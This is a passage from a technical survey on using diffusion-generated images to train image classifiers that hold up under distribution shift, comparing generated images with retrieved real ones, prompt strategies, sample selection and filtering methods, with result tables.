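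The generated images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from a diffusion model that imitates those datasets. For Tiny-ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they came from a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, which contains more photographs. The table shows percent accuracy on corrupted test images. TrivialAugment alters each image by a simple rule chosen at random, and NoisyMix combines several stronger rules.

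| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.6 | 48.1 | 24.7 |
| Generated images | 72.8 | 51.1 | 33.4 |
| TrivialAugment | 87.1 | 65.0 | 39.6 |
| NoisyMix | 92.4 | 72.4 | 40.9 |
| Generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment | 91.4 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

The generated images helped most when the generator had trained on extra data, but even then accuracy on corrupted images rose no more than the improvement on clean images would predict. On Tiny-ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 62.0% to 73.4%. If the odds of a correct answer on corrupted images stay a fixed fraction of the odds on clean ones, accuracy on corrupted images should have reached about 36%, slightly more than the 33.4% observed. By the same calculation, neither CIFAR dataset showed a gain beyond the prediction. TrivialAugment, however, reached accuracy on corrupted images well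 above what its clean accuracy predicts.

The best results on Tiny-ImageNet came from combining the methods. Style transfer repaints an image with the colours and textures of another picture, here one of 1,000 paintings. Siedel and colleagues suggest that generated images have good shapes but flawed textures, so replacing the textures keeps the useful shapes. Repainting every generated image for CIFAR-10 raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from 2.5 to 52.0, which means the images looked much less like the real data, yet using a moderate share of repainted images improved training. The reported scores are the best of three runs, so they are somewhat too high for all the methods, and the differences between NoisyMix and the combined method on CIFAR are small.

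Generated images are also standard in *adversarial training*, which prepares a classifier for images that an attacker has changed slightly to cause mistakes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that generated images substantially improve the results of this training, and that using the diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal improves them further. These gains are weak evidence about natural shifts, such as a change to sketches or to data from a new hospital, because an attacker's tiny changes are a different problem.

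Several studies suggest that the variety of the generated images matters. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, found that generators trained on a dataset overproduce its typical images. Classifiers trained on samples selected to be both realistic and unlike the typical ones did better on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and several other shifted sets than classifiers trained on other selections from the same pool.

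Newer text-to-image models can make this problem worse. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models released between 2022 and 2025. They used each model to generate 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, trained a classifier on only those images and tested it on real photographs. When the prompts were only class names, classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to be less accurate, although newer models follow prompts better. Object detectors showed the same trend. Their average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, was 20.2 after training on real images, 11.9 after training on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 after training on images from Qwen-Image (2025).

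Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the decline to newer models producing a narrow range of attractive pictures with less realistic textures. Long captions describing real photographs improved accuracy considerably but did little to make the textures more realistic. This supports the approach of Yu and colleagues, who used varied prompts to get more varied images.

Some of the lost variety comes from settings that developers can change. Most text-to-image models use *guidance*, which makes each image match its prompt more closely but also makes the images more alike. Many fast models are also *distilled*, or trained to do in a few steps what a slower model does in many. Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, used the distilled model FLUX.2-klein to generate as many images as ImageNet has photographs, then trained a ResNet-50 on them. The ResNet-50 classified 8.4%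 of real ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy rose to 34.2% when they adjusted FLUX.2-klein's first generation step to imitate the slower model it was distilled from, run without guidance. Images from the slower model itself gave 37.2%, and images from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, also without guidance, gave 44.1%.

These results are for classifiers trained on generated images alone and tested on ordinary photographs, so they don't show how much the same generators would help when their images are mixed with real data and the classifier is tested on sketches. In Bansal and Grover's experiment, the fine-tuned generator was better for training a classifier on generated images alone, but worse for preparing one for sketches. A current model may sketch a dog more accurately than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did and follow the prompt more reliably, but if its sketches are nearly identical, a classifier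 may learn little from additional ones.

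## Whether real images from the generator's training set do as well

Stable Diffusion's samples cannot contain more information than the web images it trained on, so any improvement they bring to a classifier may come indirectly from those images. A fair test therefore compares the samples with real images from the same collection. Bansal and Grover did not make this comparison.

Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* because of a puzzling earlier result. Other researchers had trained a CLIP-like model only on Stable Diffusion images made for particular recognition tasks, and it had outperformed a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, the two billion captioned web images that Stable Diffusion had learned from. Geng and colleagues pointed out that the Stable Diffusion images were not only generated but also all relevant to the tasks, whereas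 most of LAION-2B has nothing to do with aircraft or flowers. To separate the two effects, they also selected task-relevant pictures from LAION-2B.

### Fine-tuning on generated and on retrieved images

They started with a CLIP image encoder, which turns pictures into numerical features and had already been trained on LAION-2B. They then trained it further on extra images for one of five tasks: classifying ImageNet images, textures, aircraft models, car models or flower species.

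The generated images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompted with captions that the language model Llama 2 wrote from each class name. Some captions included a background ("meadow") and others a spatial relation ("next to").

They retrieved real images in two ways. The first took every LAION-2B image whose caption contained the class name. That works for a name like "fire lily" but may work less well for an abstract class such as a lined texture, which captions seldom mention. The second turned the class name into search phrases and took the images whose picture or caption CLIP rated most similar to those phrases. They used whichever method gave higher accuracy on validation data, which was caption matching for aircraft and flowers and similarity search for the rest.

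Geng and colleagues then filtered both kinds of image in the same way, keeping the 30% of each class that CLIP scored as matching their labels best. They also removed retrieved images that duplicated test images. This left 139,000 retrieved images for aircraft and about 2.6 million for ImageNet. The generated sets could be larger, because generating more images only took more computing time.

The table shows *linear probing* accuracy for aircraft, which measures how useful the encoder's features are. The experimenters froze the encoder and trained one new final layer on the task's own real training images.

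| Images used for further training | Accuracy on aircraft (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 64.9 |
| 139,000 generated | 68.7 |
| 250,000 generated | 70.7 |
| 500,000 generated | about 72 |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72 |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7 |

It took 500,000 generated images, about 33 times as many, to match 15,000 retrieved ones, and the two encoders were equal only on this measure. Geng and colleagues also measured zero-shot accuracy by applying the further-trained models directly to the test images, without the new layer. The model trained on generated images scored 28.9%, and the one trained on retrieved images scored 39.5%.

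Retrieved images matched or beat the same number of generated ones on the other four tasks too. On textures, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but larger generated sets did worse. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, generated images lowered zero-shot accuracy, while retrieved images raised it or did no harm. Adding generated aircraft images to the 139,000 retrieved ones gave a worse result than the retrieved ones alone.

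The encoder had already trained on LAION-2B, so most of the retrieved aircraft images were probably not new to it. The gain of almost 18 points must then have come largely from concentrated training on relevant, labelled images. This probably also explains much of the earlier puzzle, since prompting a generator and searching its training set both select relevant material from a huge collection.

Retrieval might have returned the benchmarks' own training photographs, so Geng and colleagues repeated the experiments after removing such images. These made up 1.9% of the retrieved data on average, and the results hardly changed.

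### Why the generated images helped less

Geng and colleagues give two reasons, both visible in the pictures. Generated images contain artefacts such as blurred edges, and get class details wrong. A real Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many generated ones had the wrong engines or wheels.

To separate the two, they put Stable Diffusion's artefacts into real photographs by adding noise to each retrieved image, at a strength between 0 and 1, and having Stable Diffusion remove it. At moderate strengths, an aeroplane keeps its correct engines but picks up the generator's artefacts. From about 0.6, the engines and wheels are distorted too. On aircraft, any amount of this treatment lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, where a tabby cat remains recognisable after heavy distortion, accuracy hardly changed below a strength of 0.5.

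Aircraft photographs treated at strength 0.5 were still much better training data than images generated from scratch, so artefacts were not the whole explanation. Even photographs with damaged engines were better. Geng and colleagues suggest that these kept the overall composition of real pictures, but did not test this.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues traced some of the artefacts to the decompressor that every Stable Diffusion sample passes through. They compressed and decompressed real ImageNet photographs, trained a classifier on the results and tested it on untouched photographs. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 70.5%. It fell from 51.6% to 37.6% for classifiers restricted to fine detail, but only from 64.5% to 63.1% for those restricted to coarse structure. This fits the aircraft result, since small parts distinguish one airliner from another.

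The generator may also have learned little about the classes. *Beyond Objects* (2025) compared methods on aircraft, cars, birds and pets, and concluded from one method's very poor score that Stable Diffusion had learned least about aircraft.

Filtering by CLIP score could not remove the errors, because CLIP scored the generated images higher on average than the retrieved ones and placed some obviously misshapen flutes above the cut-off for the best 30% of retrieved flutes. The gap between generated and retrieved images also remained with other prompts, including captions written for the retrieved images, and with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.3.

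### Classifiers trained from scratch

Burg and colleagues (2023) had already found much the same for data augmentation. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a tenth of ImageNet, about 127,000 photographs. They doubled this training set in different ways, such as adding images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.4 or images retrieved from LAION-5B, the larger collection that includes the generator's training data.

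| Added to a tenth of ImageNet | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2 |
| Generated images, varied prompt templates | 60.9 |
| Generated images, generator fine-tuned on the photographs | 61.2 |
| Retrieved images | 62.6 |
| Another tenth of ImageNet | 70.2 |

The best generator achieved about three quarters of the gain from retrieval. This shortfall was much smaller than on aircraft, possibly because ImageNet's broad categories depend less on fine detail. With all of ImageNet, retrieval's lead shrank to 0.2 points, about the size of the error bars, so the two were roughly tied. Retrieval took 28.5 hours on a machine without a graphics processor, while generating the images took 867 hours of graphics-processor time.

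Neither group tested on shifted images, and Geng and colleagues leave robustness to later work, so the large gains on sketches that Bansal and Grover reported have not been compared with this baseline. A search for "a sketch of a dog" would probably find plenty of drawings on the web, so I expect retrieval to do well on sketches. The test sketches also came from the web, so an experimenter would have to remove them from the search results.

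### Rare things and requested variations

A search can only return images that already exist. Burg and colleagues had to drop ten ImageNet classes because retrieval found too few images for them, and Geng and colleagues found no more than 139,000 usable aircraft images by searching all two billion LAION-2B captions. A generator isn't limited to existing images, and it can combine things on request.

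This argument is weak for rare objects. A generator learns little about something that appears in only a few training images, but a search can still find those images. *ImageRAG* (2025) describes concepts that SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, struggled to draw but a CLIP search retrieved.

The case for generated images is stronger for unusual combinations of common things, such as the tortoise in the water. Geng and colleagues themselves suggest generating compositions that are rare or absent in the source data. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) comes closest to testing this with a classifier. Its method makes a model rely less on misleading attributes, such as a background that usually accompanies a class, by training it on extra categories built around those attributes. The extra images can be generated or retrieved, and generated ones improved accuracy more. The proposed explanation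 is that generation can match the required attribute more exactly. This is a single comparison within a study of something else, but it contradicts any rule that retrieval always works better.

*Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) deals with pictures of empty objects, which existing datasets rarely show clearly. Training on about 12,000 generated images helped much more than training on the same number of real ones from an image collection and a video collection. But the trained model was itself an image generator, and the real images did not come from its original training set, so this is only indirect evidence on whether real training images do as well.

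Sometimes a real image is available, but the task needs a different view of it. *SynGallery* (2026) uses synthetic gallery views of paintings to train a system to recognise individual works in the Metropolitan Museum. Training on 12,403 synthetic views gave a score of 73.47 on a measure of retrieval precision, compared with 67.18 for the same number of the museum's catalogue photographs, from which the views derive. A fairer comparison would use real gallery photographs of the same paintings. The web has plenty of these for famous works but perhaps none for obscure ones.

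### Newer generators

Geng and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.x because no other modern text-to-image model had public training data to search. The lack of public data makes it hard to repeat their comparison with current models, and the evidence on whether the gap has closed is indirect.

Newer models follow prompts better, so they may also make fewer mistakes with engines, but their textures are less realistic. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also measured *coverage*, the share of real images that have at least one generated image close to them in CLIP's feature space. Classifiers did better when coverage was higher, and detailed captions raised it considerably. However, those captions described individual real training photographs, so a developer without the photographs could not have written them.

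Coverage also matters in theory. Odunlami and colleagues prove that a classifier trained only on generated data can improve with more samples at the ordinary rate if the generator gives every kind of real image enough probability. They add that one can hardly verify this condition in realistic settings.

### When the source images are out of reach

Retrieval also requires a collection that the user can search. LAION distributes web addresses and captions, and the linked images disappear over time. Burg and colleagues had to request up to 14 times as many images as they needed, and a later search returned different ones. The images also keep their original licences, and other collections are private. Geng and colleagues avoided the full LAION-5B because it may contain child sexual abuse material. They accept that generated images remain valuable when nobody can use the source, since the generator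 still contains some of its information. This argument is weaker when licences are the obstacle, because the generator learned from the same unlicensed images.

A user can also give the generator information that the web collection lacks. Geng and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and colleagues, who trained Stable Diffusion further on real medical images and used its samples to train a classifier. This classifier outperformed one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. Because the generator had learned from real medical data as well as the web images, the result is better evidence for adapting a generator than for choosing generated images over retrieved ones.

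The objection does not apply to own-data generators, because there is nothing further to retrieve.

For generators trained on outside data, the retrieval experiments are good evidence that any gain comes mostly from the real images the generator was trained on, and that generation loses some of their benefit. They do not settle whether a user who cannot get those images should generate some. For that user, the relevant comparison is with adding no images, and those results vary. Burg and colleagues' classifier, trained from scratch on few photographs, gained about four points. Geng and colleagues' pretrained encoder gained on aircraft and textures but lost zero-shot accuracy on the other three tasks. It had already trained on the web images that the generator learned from, so the samples had less to add.

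## Choosing which samples to generate

Developers can choose which images to generate for a training set, and a classifier learns far more from some than from others. The usual loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to an image's label. Training on an image pushes up the score for its label with a strength of $1-p$. The strength is 0.01 for a generated dog that the classifier recognises with 99% confidence, and 0.5, fifty times as large, for one that it recognises with 50% confidence.

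But the generator may draw a wolf when the prompt asked for a dog. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 2%, training on the image pushes it towards "dog", the wrong answer, with a strength of 0.98. We therefore can't tell the most instructive images from mislabelled ones by the loss alone.

### Fidelity and variety

In most text-to-image diffusion models, the guidance scale $w$ trades accuracy against variety. At each step the model predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the prompt ($\epsilon_c$) and once without it ($\epsilon_0$), and combines the two:

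$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_0 + w(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_0)$$

With a guidance weight of $w = 1$, the model makes its ordinary prediction for the prompt, and larger weights exaggerate the prompt's effect on that prediction. Sampling this way draws each image $x$ with probability roughly proportional to $p(x|c)\,p(c|x)^{w-1}$, which favours images that clearly match the prompt $c$ and makes ambiguous ones rare. Many of the ambiguous images would have had the wrong label, but others would have shown the half-hidden dogs and odd poses that a classifier needs in its training data.

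*GenDataAgent* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at two guidance scales. At 7.5, repeating a caption with different random seeds gave very similar images. At 2, the images varied more but were much worse. The researchers kept 7.5 and used the language model Llama 2 to vary the captions instead, so that a cat "on a couch" became a cat "napping on a cozy throw blanket". On ImageNet-100, the rewritten captions raised accuracy from 89.1% to 89.9%.

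The same trade-off appears when the generator receives a real photograph along with the class name. In *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough for Effective Training Image Generation*, Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025) randomly erased a fraction of the photograph's CLIP features before passing them to the generator. The outputs all resembled the photograph when nothing was erased, but when only the class name remained, the generator sometimes drew the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word or used the wrong style. They chose to erase 40%. The best version also mixed the features of two photographs of the same class. On 90 ImageNet classes, it beat conditioning on an unaltered photograph by about 4 points overall and 8 points on the classes with the fewest real images.

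### Prompts that change one feature

An *interventional prompt* changes something about an image that should not affect its class, such as the background or the artistic style. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels, and 950 of its 1,000 cow photographs show grass while 950 of its 1,000 camel photographs show sand. It can get 95% of them right from the ground alone, so training does little to make it learn the shape of a cow, and it will probably classify a cow on a beach as a camel.

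To fix this, the developer lists four kinds of ground (grass, sand, snow and road) and generates 500 cows and 500 camels on each. The enlarged set has 3,000 images per class. Cows appear on grass 1,450 times and on sand 550 times, and camels the reverse. A classifier that looks only at the ground, and guesses on snow and road, gets 65% right. To do better, a classifier has to learn something about the animals.

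Both classes need generated images. If the developer generated only cows, the classifier could learn to label any image with the generator's artefacts as a cow. Even if the generated images are balanced, the ground still predicts the label for 95% of the real photographs, so a network that can tell real images from generated ones could keep relying on the ground to classify the real ones.

Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, tested such prompts on four benchmarks that contain the same classes in several *domains*, such as photographs and cartoons. They trained on one domain, tested on the others and repeated this for each domain. They made the extra images with SDEdit, which adds noise to a real image and has a diffusion model remove it under a new prompt. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with prompts like "a sketch of an elephant". The table shows a ResNet-50's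 average accuracy, in percent, compared with the best of ten other augmentation and training methods.

| Benchmark | Plain training | Best competing method | Interventional prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photo, art, cartoon, sketch) | 61.96 | 68.89 (L2D) | 76.43 |
| OfficeHome (art, clip art, product, real) | 61.94 | 63.02 (RandAugment) | 64.66 |
| NICO++ (dim light, grass, water and others) | 69.95 | 70.63 (MixUp) | 71.12 |
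| DomainNet (six styles, including sketches) | 25.26 | 26.46 (ACVC) | 31.94 |

The prompts lead the second-best method by 7.5 points on PACS and 5.5 on DomainNet, the two benchmarks that include sketches, but by under 2 points on the others. A different competitor came second on each benchmark. On average, the prompts beat plain training by 6.3 points, while PixMix, the best competitor, beat it by only 1.1. Elaborate prompts made little difference overall, but on NICO++ prompts from a language model did better, reaching 73.7%, probably because a bare domain name such as "rock" describes a scene poorly.

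Yuan and colleagues also tested classifiers on benchmarks where the background, the texture or a person's gender is a shortcut to the label. Training on images from prompts that varied the relevant feature reduced the classifier's reliance on it in all three cases. Conventional methods helped only when they altered the right feature. For example, PixMix, which blends images with fractals, left the classifier more dependent on gender than plain training did.

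They then searched Stable Diffusion's training images with the same prompts. On the domain benchmarks, the retrieved images did better than generated ones on OfficeHome, slightly worse on PACS, and worse on NICO++ and DomainNet. Retrieval is therefore still competitive when the test images are drawings. On the shortcut benchmarks, retrieval did worse than most ways of generating images. This fits the earlier argument about the tortoise in the water, since a search finds few pictures of unusual combinations.

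### Blending generators from several domains

The prompts depend on a generator trained on outside data. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Classifiers via Generative Interpolation*, used generators trained only on the classifier's own domains. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a class-conditional GAN, StyleGAN2, on one domain, such as photographs.
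2. Fine-tune a copy of it on each of the other training domains.
3. Average the weights of the resulting generators $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$ to get a new one, $\theta = \alpha_1\theta_1 + \dots + \alpha_K\theta_K$, where the $\alpha_k$ are non-negative and sum to 1.
4. Draw samples from the blend, swapping parts of the random codes between samples for more variety, and train the classifier on these and the real images.

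The averaging works because all the generators start from the same network, so corresponding weights keep roughly the same role. Fine-tuning also gives better samples than training each generator separately. A generator trained only on the PACS sketches had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 96.3, compared with 20.2 for one trained first on photographs and then fine-tuned on the sketches.

On PACS, Bai and colleagues trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. Their method reached 83.2% with a ResNet-18, compared with 79.1% for plain training and 80.1% for Mixup, which blends pairs of images pixel by pixel. In a separate test with much lower accuracy, samples from an ordinary StyleGAN2 added 1.0 point, blending the weights added 2.0 more, and swapping the codes added 0.6.

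They also tested new combinations of six kinds of vehicle and six viewpoints, leaving one viewpoint per vehicle out of training. Blended generators produced the missing views, and accuracy on those views rose from 71.4% to 75.3%. The best competing method, which learns features that predict the label equally well in every domain, reached 73.6%. The training set contained 30 of the 36 combinations, so the result agrees with the earlier digit experiments, in which generators trained on most of the pairs filled in the missing ones.

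On coloured digits, where colour is a misleading clue, the samples raised the accuracy of plain training from 55.9% to 64.3%. Bai and colleagues' main result is 68.0%, but that comes from combining the samples with the competing method just mentioned. They report that method's accuracy without the samples as 60.0% in one comparison and 55.9% in another, so it is unclear how much the samples improved it.

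### Generating near the examples a classifier finds hard

Another group of methods uses the classifier's own progress to choose samples. GenDataAgent starts with a copy of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on the training images, and then works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on real images for 30 epochs, saving it every 10.
2. Find the real images to whose correct label it gives the lowest probability.
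3. Rewrite their captions with Llama 2 and generate new images from them.
4. Discard some of the generated images in each class, choosing those for which the effect of each pixel on the class score changed least across the three saved classifiers.
5. Train on the rest together with the real images, then return to step 2.

The method looks for hard examples among real images, whose labels are reliable, so it partly avoids confusing hard examples with mislabelled ones. The filter in step 4 is meant to catch the remaining cases. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that a genuine member of a class affects training strongly at first and less once the classifier has learned it, while an outlier's effect stays about the same.

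On ImageNet-100, a ResNet-50 trained on real images alone scored 87.4%. Adding images from a similar generator without feedback gave 88.6%, choosing them by their similarity to the training images gave 88.9%, and GenDataAgent gave 90.1%. On a dataset of 200 bird species, real images alone gave 83.1%. Adding ten unselected generated images per real one lowered this to 78.4%, while adding one selected image for every ten real ones raised it to 84.1%.

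The evidence on shifted data is limited. Li, Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on blurred and noisy images, which represent natural shifts poorly. GenDataAgent beat the version without feedback by 1.5 points on clean ImageNet-100 images, 1.6 on blurred ones and 1.8 on noisy ones, so feedback added hardly any robustness beyond the gain on clean images. They did not include a classifier trained only on real images in this test.

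Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, address the diminishing returns from simply adding more generated data. Earlier work generated a large set and pruned it, whereas their method steers the generator directly towards informative samples. They show theoretically how training on challenging examples improves the rate at which accuracy grows with data, and report better experimental results from far fewer samples and training steps.

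Xiang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets*, published in August, treat hard examples more gently. Every five epochs, they compute a *learning state* for each real image:

$$L = \ell - \beta\,\frac{\ell_{old} - \ell}{\ell_{old}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the current loss, $\ell_{old}$ is the loss five epochs earlier and $\beta$ is a positive constant. A high value means the classifier gets the image wrong and is not improving on it. The method cuts out the object, rotates, shrinks or partly masks it, and has a diffusion model paint a new background around it. The higher the learning state, the less the method alters the object. GenDataAgent decides how many images to generate near a hard example, while Xiang and colleagues decide how far each image should depart from the original, so the two approaches do not contradict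 each other.

Xiang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on nine small datasets. With their method, it averaged 81.8% accuracy on the six natural-image datasets, compared with 77.3% with ActGen, the best earlier method that uses feedback. Little of this gain came from feedback on the model's learning state. On the Pets dataset, the full method scored 89.7%, the same method without feedback 88.9%, and the version that altered hard images most 88.6%. Replacing the way it combines objects and backgrounds with ordinary image-to-image editing lowered accuracy more, to 86.2%. Xiang and colleagues compared these components only on Pets, which has no deliberate distribution shift, so the results don't show whether either component helps under one.

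### Filtering samples after generation

The simplest way to select samples is to generate images freely, score each one with another model and drop the lowest-scoring ones. Yuan and colleagues used CLIP to check that each image matched both its class and its intended domain. Filtering brought no consistent improvement on their shifted test sets, whatever proportion of images they removed. Geng and colleagues had already found that CLIP filtering let through images of misshapen flutes, so part of the problem is that CLIP misses errors.

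A filter can also reject good samples. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, scored generated images with a classifier trained only on the real data, which tended to remove useful images that differed from the real ones. For classifiers trained from scratch on common objects, the harm from losing samples usually outweighed the benefit of removing bad ones. The problem should be worse under a distribution shift, because a classifier that fails on most sketches would also reject most correctly drawn generated sketches.

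CLIP worked better on rare species when Li, Shi and colleagues asked it whether an image showed a bird at all, rather than which bird. On aircraft, they raised accuracy from 59.4% to 60.8% by combining this kind of filter, set to remove 10% of the samples, with better prompts, but they did not separate the two effects. The curation by Liu and colleagues, which did help on ImageNet-Sketch, also favoured atypical samples, which a filter for class membership tends to remove.

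### Seven methods under one protocol

Published comparisons of these methods differ in their generators, classifiers and training schedules. In March 2026, Li, Shi and colleagues reimplemented seven diffusion-based methods in a common framework, UniDiffDA. All used the same small training sets, five generated images per real image, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 or a model derived from it. The seven did not include generative interpolation, the feedback methods or interventional prompts as Yuan and colleagues used them. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent.

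| Task | Real images only | Best method tested | Worst method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (common objects) | 49.95 | 76.11 (GIF) | 62.74 (DiffuseMix) |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.22 | 71.37 (Diff-Mix) | 58.63 (DiffuseMix) |
| Birds, 5 images per species | 52.24 | 63.41 (Diff-Mix) | 52.32 (GIF) |
| Blood cells, 5 images per type | 60.00 | 70.67 (Real Guidance) | 58.03 (Diff-Mix) |
| 810 species of animals, plants and fungi | 41.88 | 38.96 (Real Guidance) | 32.91 (Diff-Aug) |

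No method won everywhere, and on the last task all four methods tested did worse than no generated images at all.

The most important choice was how much noise to add to each real image before regenerating it. On common objects, more noise helped. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the accuracy of the simplest method, Real Guidance, from 55.0% to 65.4% on Caltech-101. On birds, a strength of 0.9 made an untuned generator draw the wrong species, and the best strength was 0.1, which produces near-copies. After fine-tuning on the bird photographs, the generator could use 0.9 safely. Newer generators did not help. With one of the methods, replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5 with version 3.5 lowered accuracy on birds from 60.4% to 44.7%, below the accuracy without generated images.

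How the generated images were used in training mattered almost as much. Adding them all to the real images makes each epoch six times as long. Li, Shi and colleagues also tried randomly replacing real images with generated ones, which keeps the epoch the same length. With replacement, GIF's gain fell from 26.2 points to 6.4 on Caltech-101 and from 13.0 to 7.6 on CIFAR-100. They attribute the difference to the larger amount of data, but the extra training steps may explain some of it.

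Li, Shi and colleagues do not compare their results with the originally published gains, but other papers show how much the baseline can affect a gain. Xiang and colleagues also tested GIF on 100 CIFAR-100 images per class, with five generated images per real one. GIF raised their classifier's accuracy from 35.0% to 61.1%, a gain of 26.1 points. This was twice the gain in UniDiffDA, where accuracy rose from 55.2% to 68.2%, but the final accuracy was lower, so GIF did not work better in Xiang and colleagues' experiment. Li, Shi and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and batch size for UniDiffDA on real images alone.

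Accuracy also improved on shifted data. Li, Shi and colleagues trained on 20 real images per class from DomainNet and named the target domain in the prompts. Diff-Mix, the best method, raised accuracy on real images from 24.5% to 49.7% and on sketches from 2.3% to 24.9%. If the ratio of the odds of a correct answer on sketches to the odds on real images had stayed the same, sketch accuracy would have reached only about 7%. The test did not include a conventional augmentation method.

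Diff-Mix takes a photograph of one class and prompts the generator to replace the subject with another class while keeping the background. It therefore puts land animals in the sea without anyone having to identify the background as a problem. Diff-Mix fine-tunes its generator, a step that removed most of the gain on sketches in Bansal and Grover's experiment. The results may differ because Diff-Mix used lighter fine-tuning, with only 20 images per class, or because its prompts still named the domain.

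### What the developer has to know about the shift

When the prompt names the test domain, the classifier trains on the same kind of image it will be tested on, though not on the test images themselves. Yuan and colleagues measured how much this matters by repeating their PACS experiment without generating any images of the test domain. Average accuracy fell only from 76.4% to 76.0%, and they conclude that a precise description of the target is unnecessary. The results for each training domain, shown in the table as percent accuracy on the other three domains, are less reassuring.

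| Training domain | Best competing method | Prompts that omit the test domain | Prompts that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 79.63 | 81.21 | 82.67 |
| Photographs | 58.41 | 57.54 | 62.94 |
| Sketches | 59.81 | 80.60 | 73.78 |
| Cartoons | 83.15 | 84.76 | 86.33 |

The average combines two large differences in opposite directions. For a classifier trained on photographs, which is the usual case, naming the test domain in the prompts helped by 5.4 points, and prompts that left it out did slightly worse than the best competing method. For a classifier trained on sketches, leaving it out helped by 6.8 points. The sketch result has no obvious explanation, so chance or some detail of the set-up may have affected these figures. Most of the lead over other methods comes from the sketch-trained classifier. Leaving a domain out of the prompts also does not make it new to Stable Diffusion, which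 had trained on many sketches, nor does it remove related styles such as cartoons from the generated images.

To break a shortcut, the developer must know that the classifier relies on the ground, but need not know which ground the test cows will stand on. Generating cows in snow and on roads may be enough to prepare the classifier for cows in a car park. This leaves more of the test truly unseen, but it doesn't help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed. Yuan and colleagues also found that prompts failed for target domains that were foreign to Stable Diffusion or hard to describe in words.

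Generative interpolation needs labelled data from several domains but no description of the target domain. Its samples lie between the training domains, so it is most likely to help when the target does too. Selecting samples by the classifier's state also needs no description of the target, but the images the classifier finds hard are still photographs and may have little in common with a sketch. Li, Chen and colleagues recommend filtering less strictly when the test data will be shifted, so that more unusual samples are kept, but they did not test this advice on a natural shift.

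## How the gain depends on dataset size

An experiment with generated data involves three datasets, each with its own size. The *real set* holds the labelled real images the classifier trains on. The *generator's training set* holds the images the generator learned from. The *generated set* holds the samples the developer adds. Researchers who say that generated data help most where data are scarce usually mean that the real set is small, while those who report diminishing returns mean that the generated set is large.

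An own-data generator trains on the same real photographs as the classifier, so a new photograph helps the classifier both directly and by improving the generator's samples. An outside-data generator has already finished training on web images, so its samples stay the same as the developer collects more photographs.

### How many generated images replace a real one

Wang and colleagues tried to work out an exchange rate between the two kinds of image. They trained classifiers on real sets of several sizes, adding either more real images or generated ones, and fitted a curve to the accuracies. From the curve they read off how many generated images gave the same accuracy as a given number of extra real ones, and summarised the answers in a formula:

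$$\frac{g}{n} \approx c_1^{\,n/N_0}\left(c_2^{\,r/n} - 1\right)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the real set, $r$ is the number of real images added, and $g$ is the number of generated images that would help as much. $N_0$ is a tenth of the full dataset's size, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fitted constants. If $c_1$ is below 1, generated images become more valuable as the real set grows. $c_2$ is above 1 in every fit, so matching each additional real image takes more generated images than matching the previous one.

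For ImageNet-100, $N_0$ is 13,000. Suppose a developer has 13,000 photographs and wants the accuracy that another 13,000 would bring. For the own-data generator, a large diffusion model, the constants are 0.94 and 37.84, so the developer needs 0.94 × (37.84 − 1) ≈ 34.6 generated images per real image, or about 450,000. For Stable Diffusion 3, the constants are 1.51 and 1.68, so the developer needs 1.51 × (1.68 − 1) ≈ 1.03 per real image, or about 13,000.

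Wang and colleagues started from 6,500, 26,000 and 130,000 photographs and never added more than ten own-data images per real one, so neither number comes from an experiment with 13,000 photographs. The table compares the formula with their runs for a developer who wants to match the gain from doubling the real set. The last column is rough because it interpolates linearly between neighbouring runs.

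| Dataset and generator | Real images at the start | Generated images per extra real one, by the formula | The same, from the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, own-data | 500 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| | 5,000 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| | 25,000 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 500 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| | 5,000 | 3.2 | more than 5 |
| | 25,000 | 25 | more than 2 |
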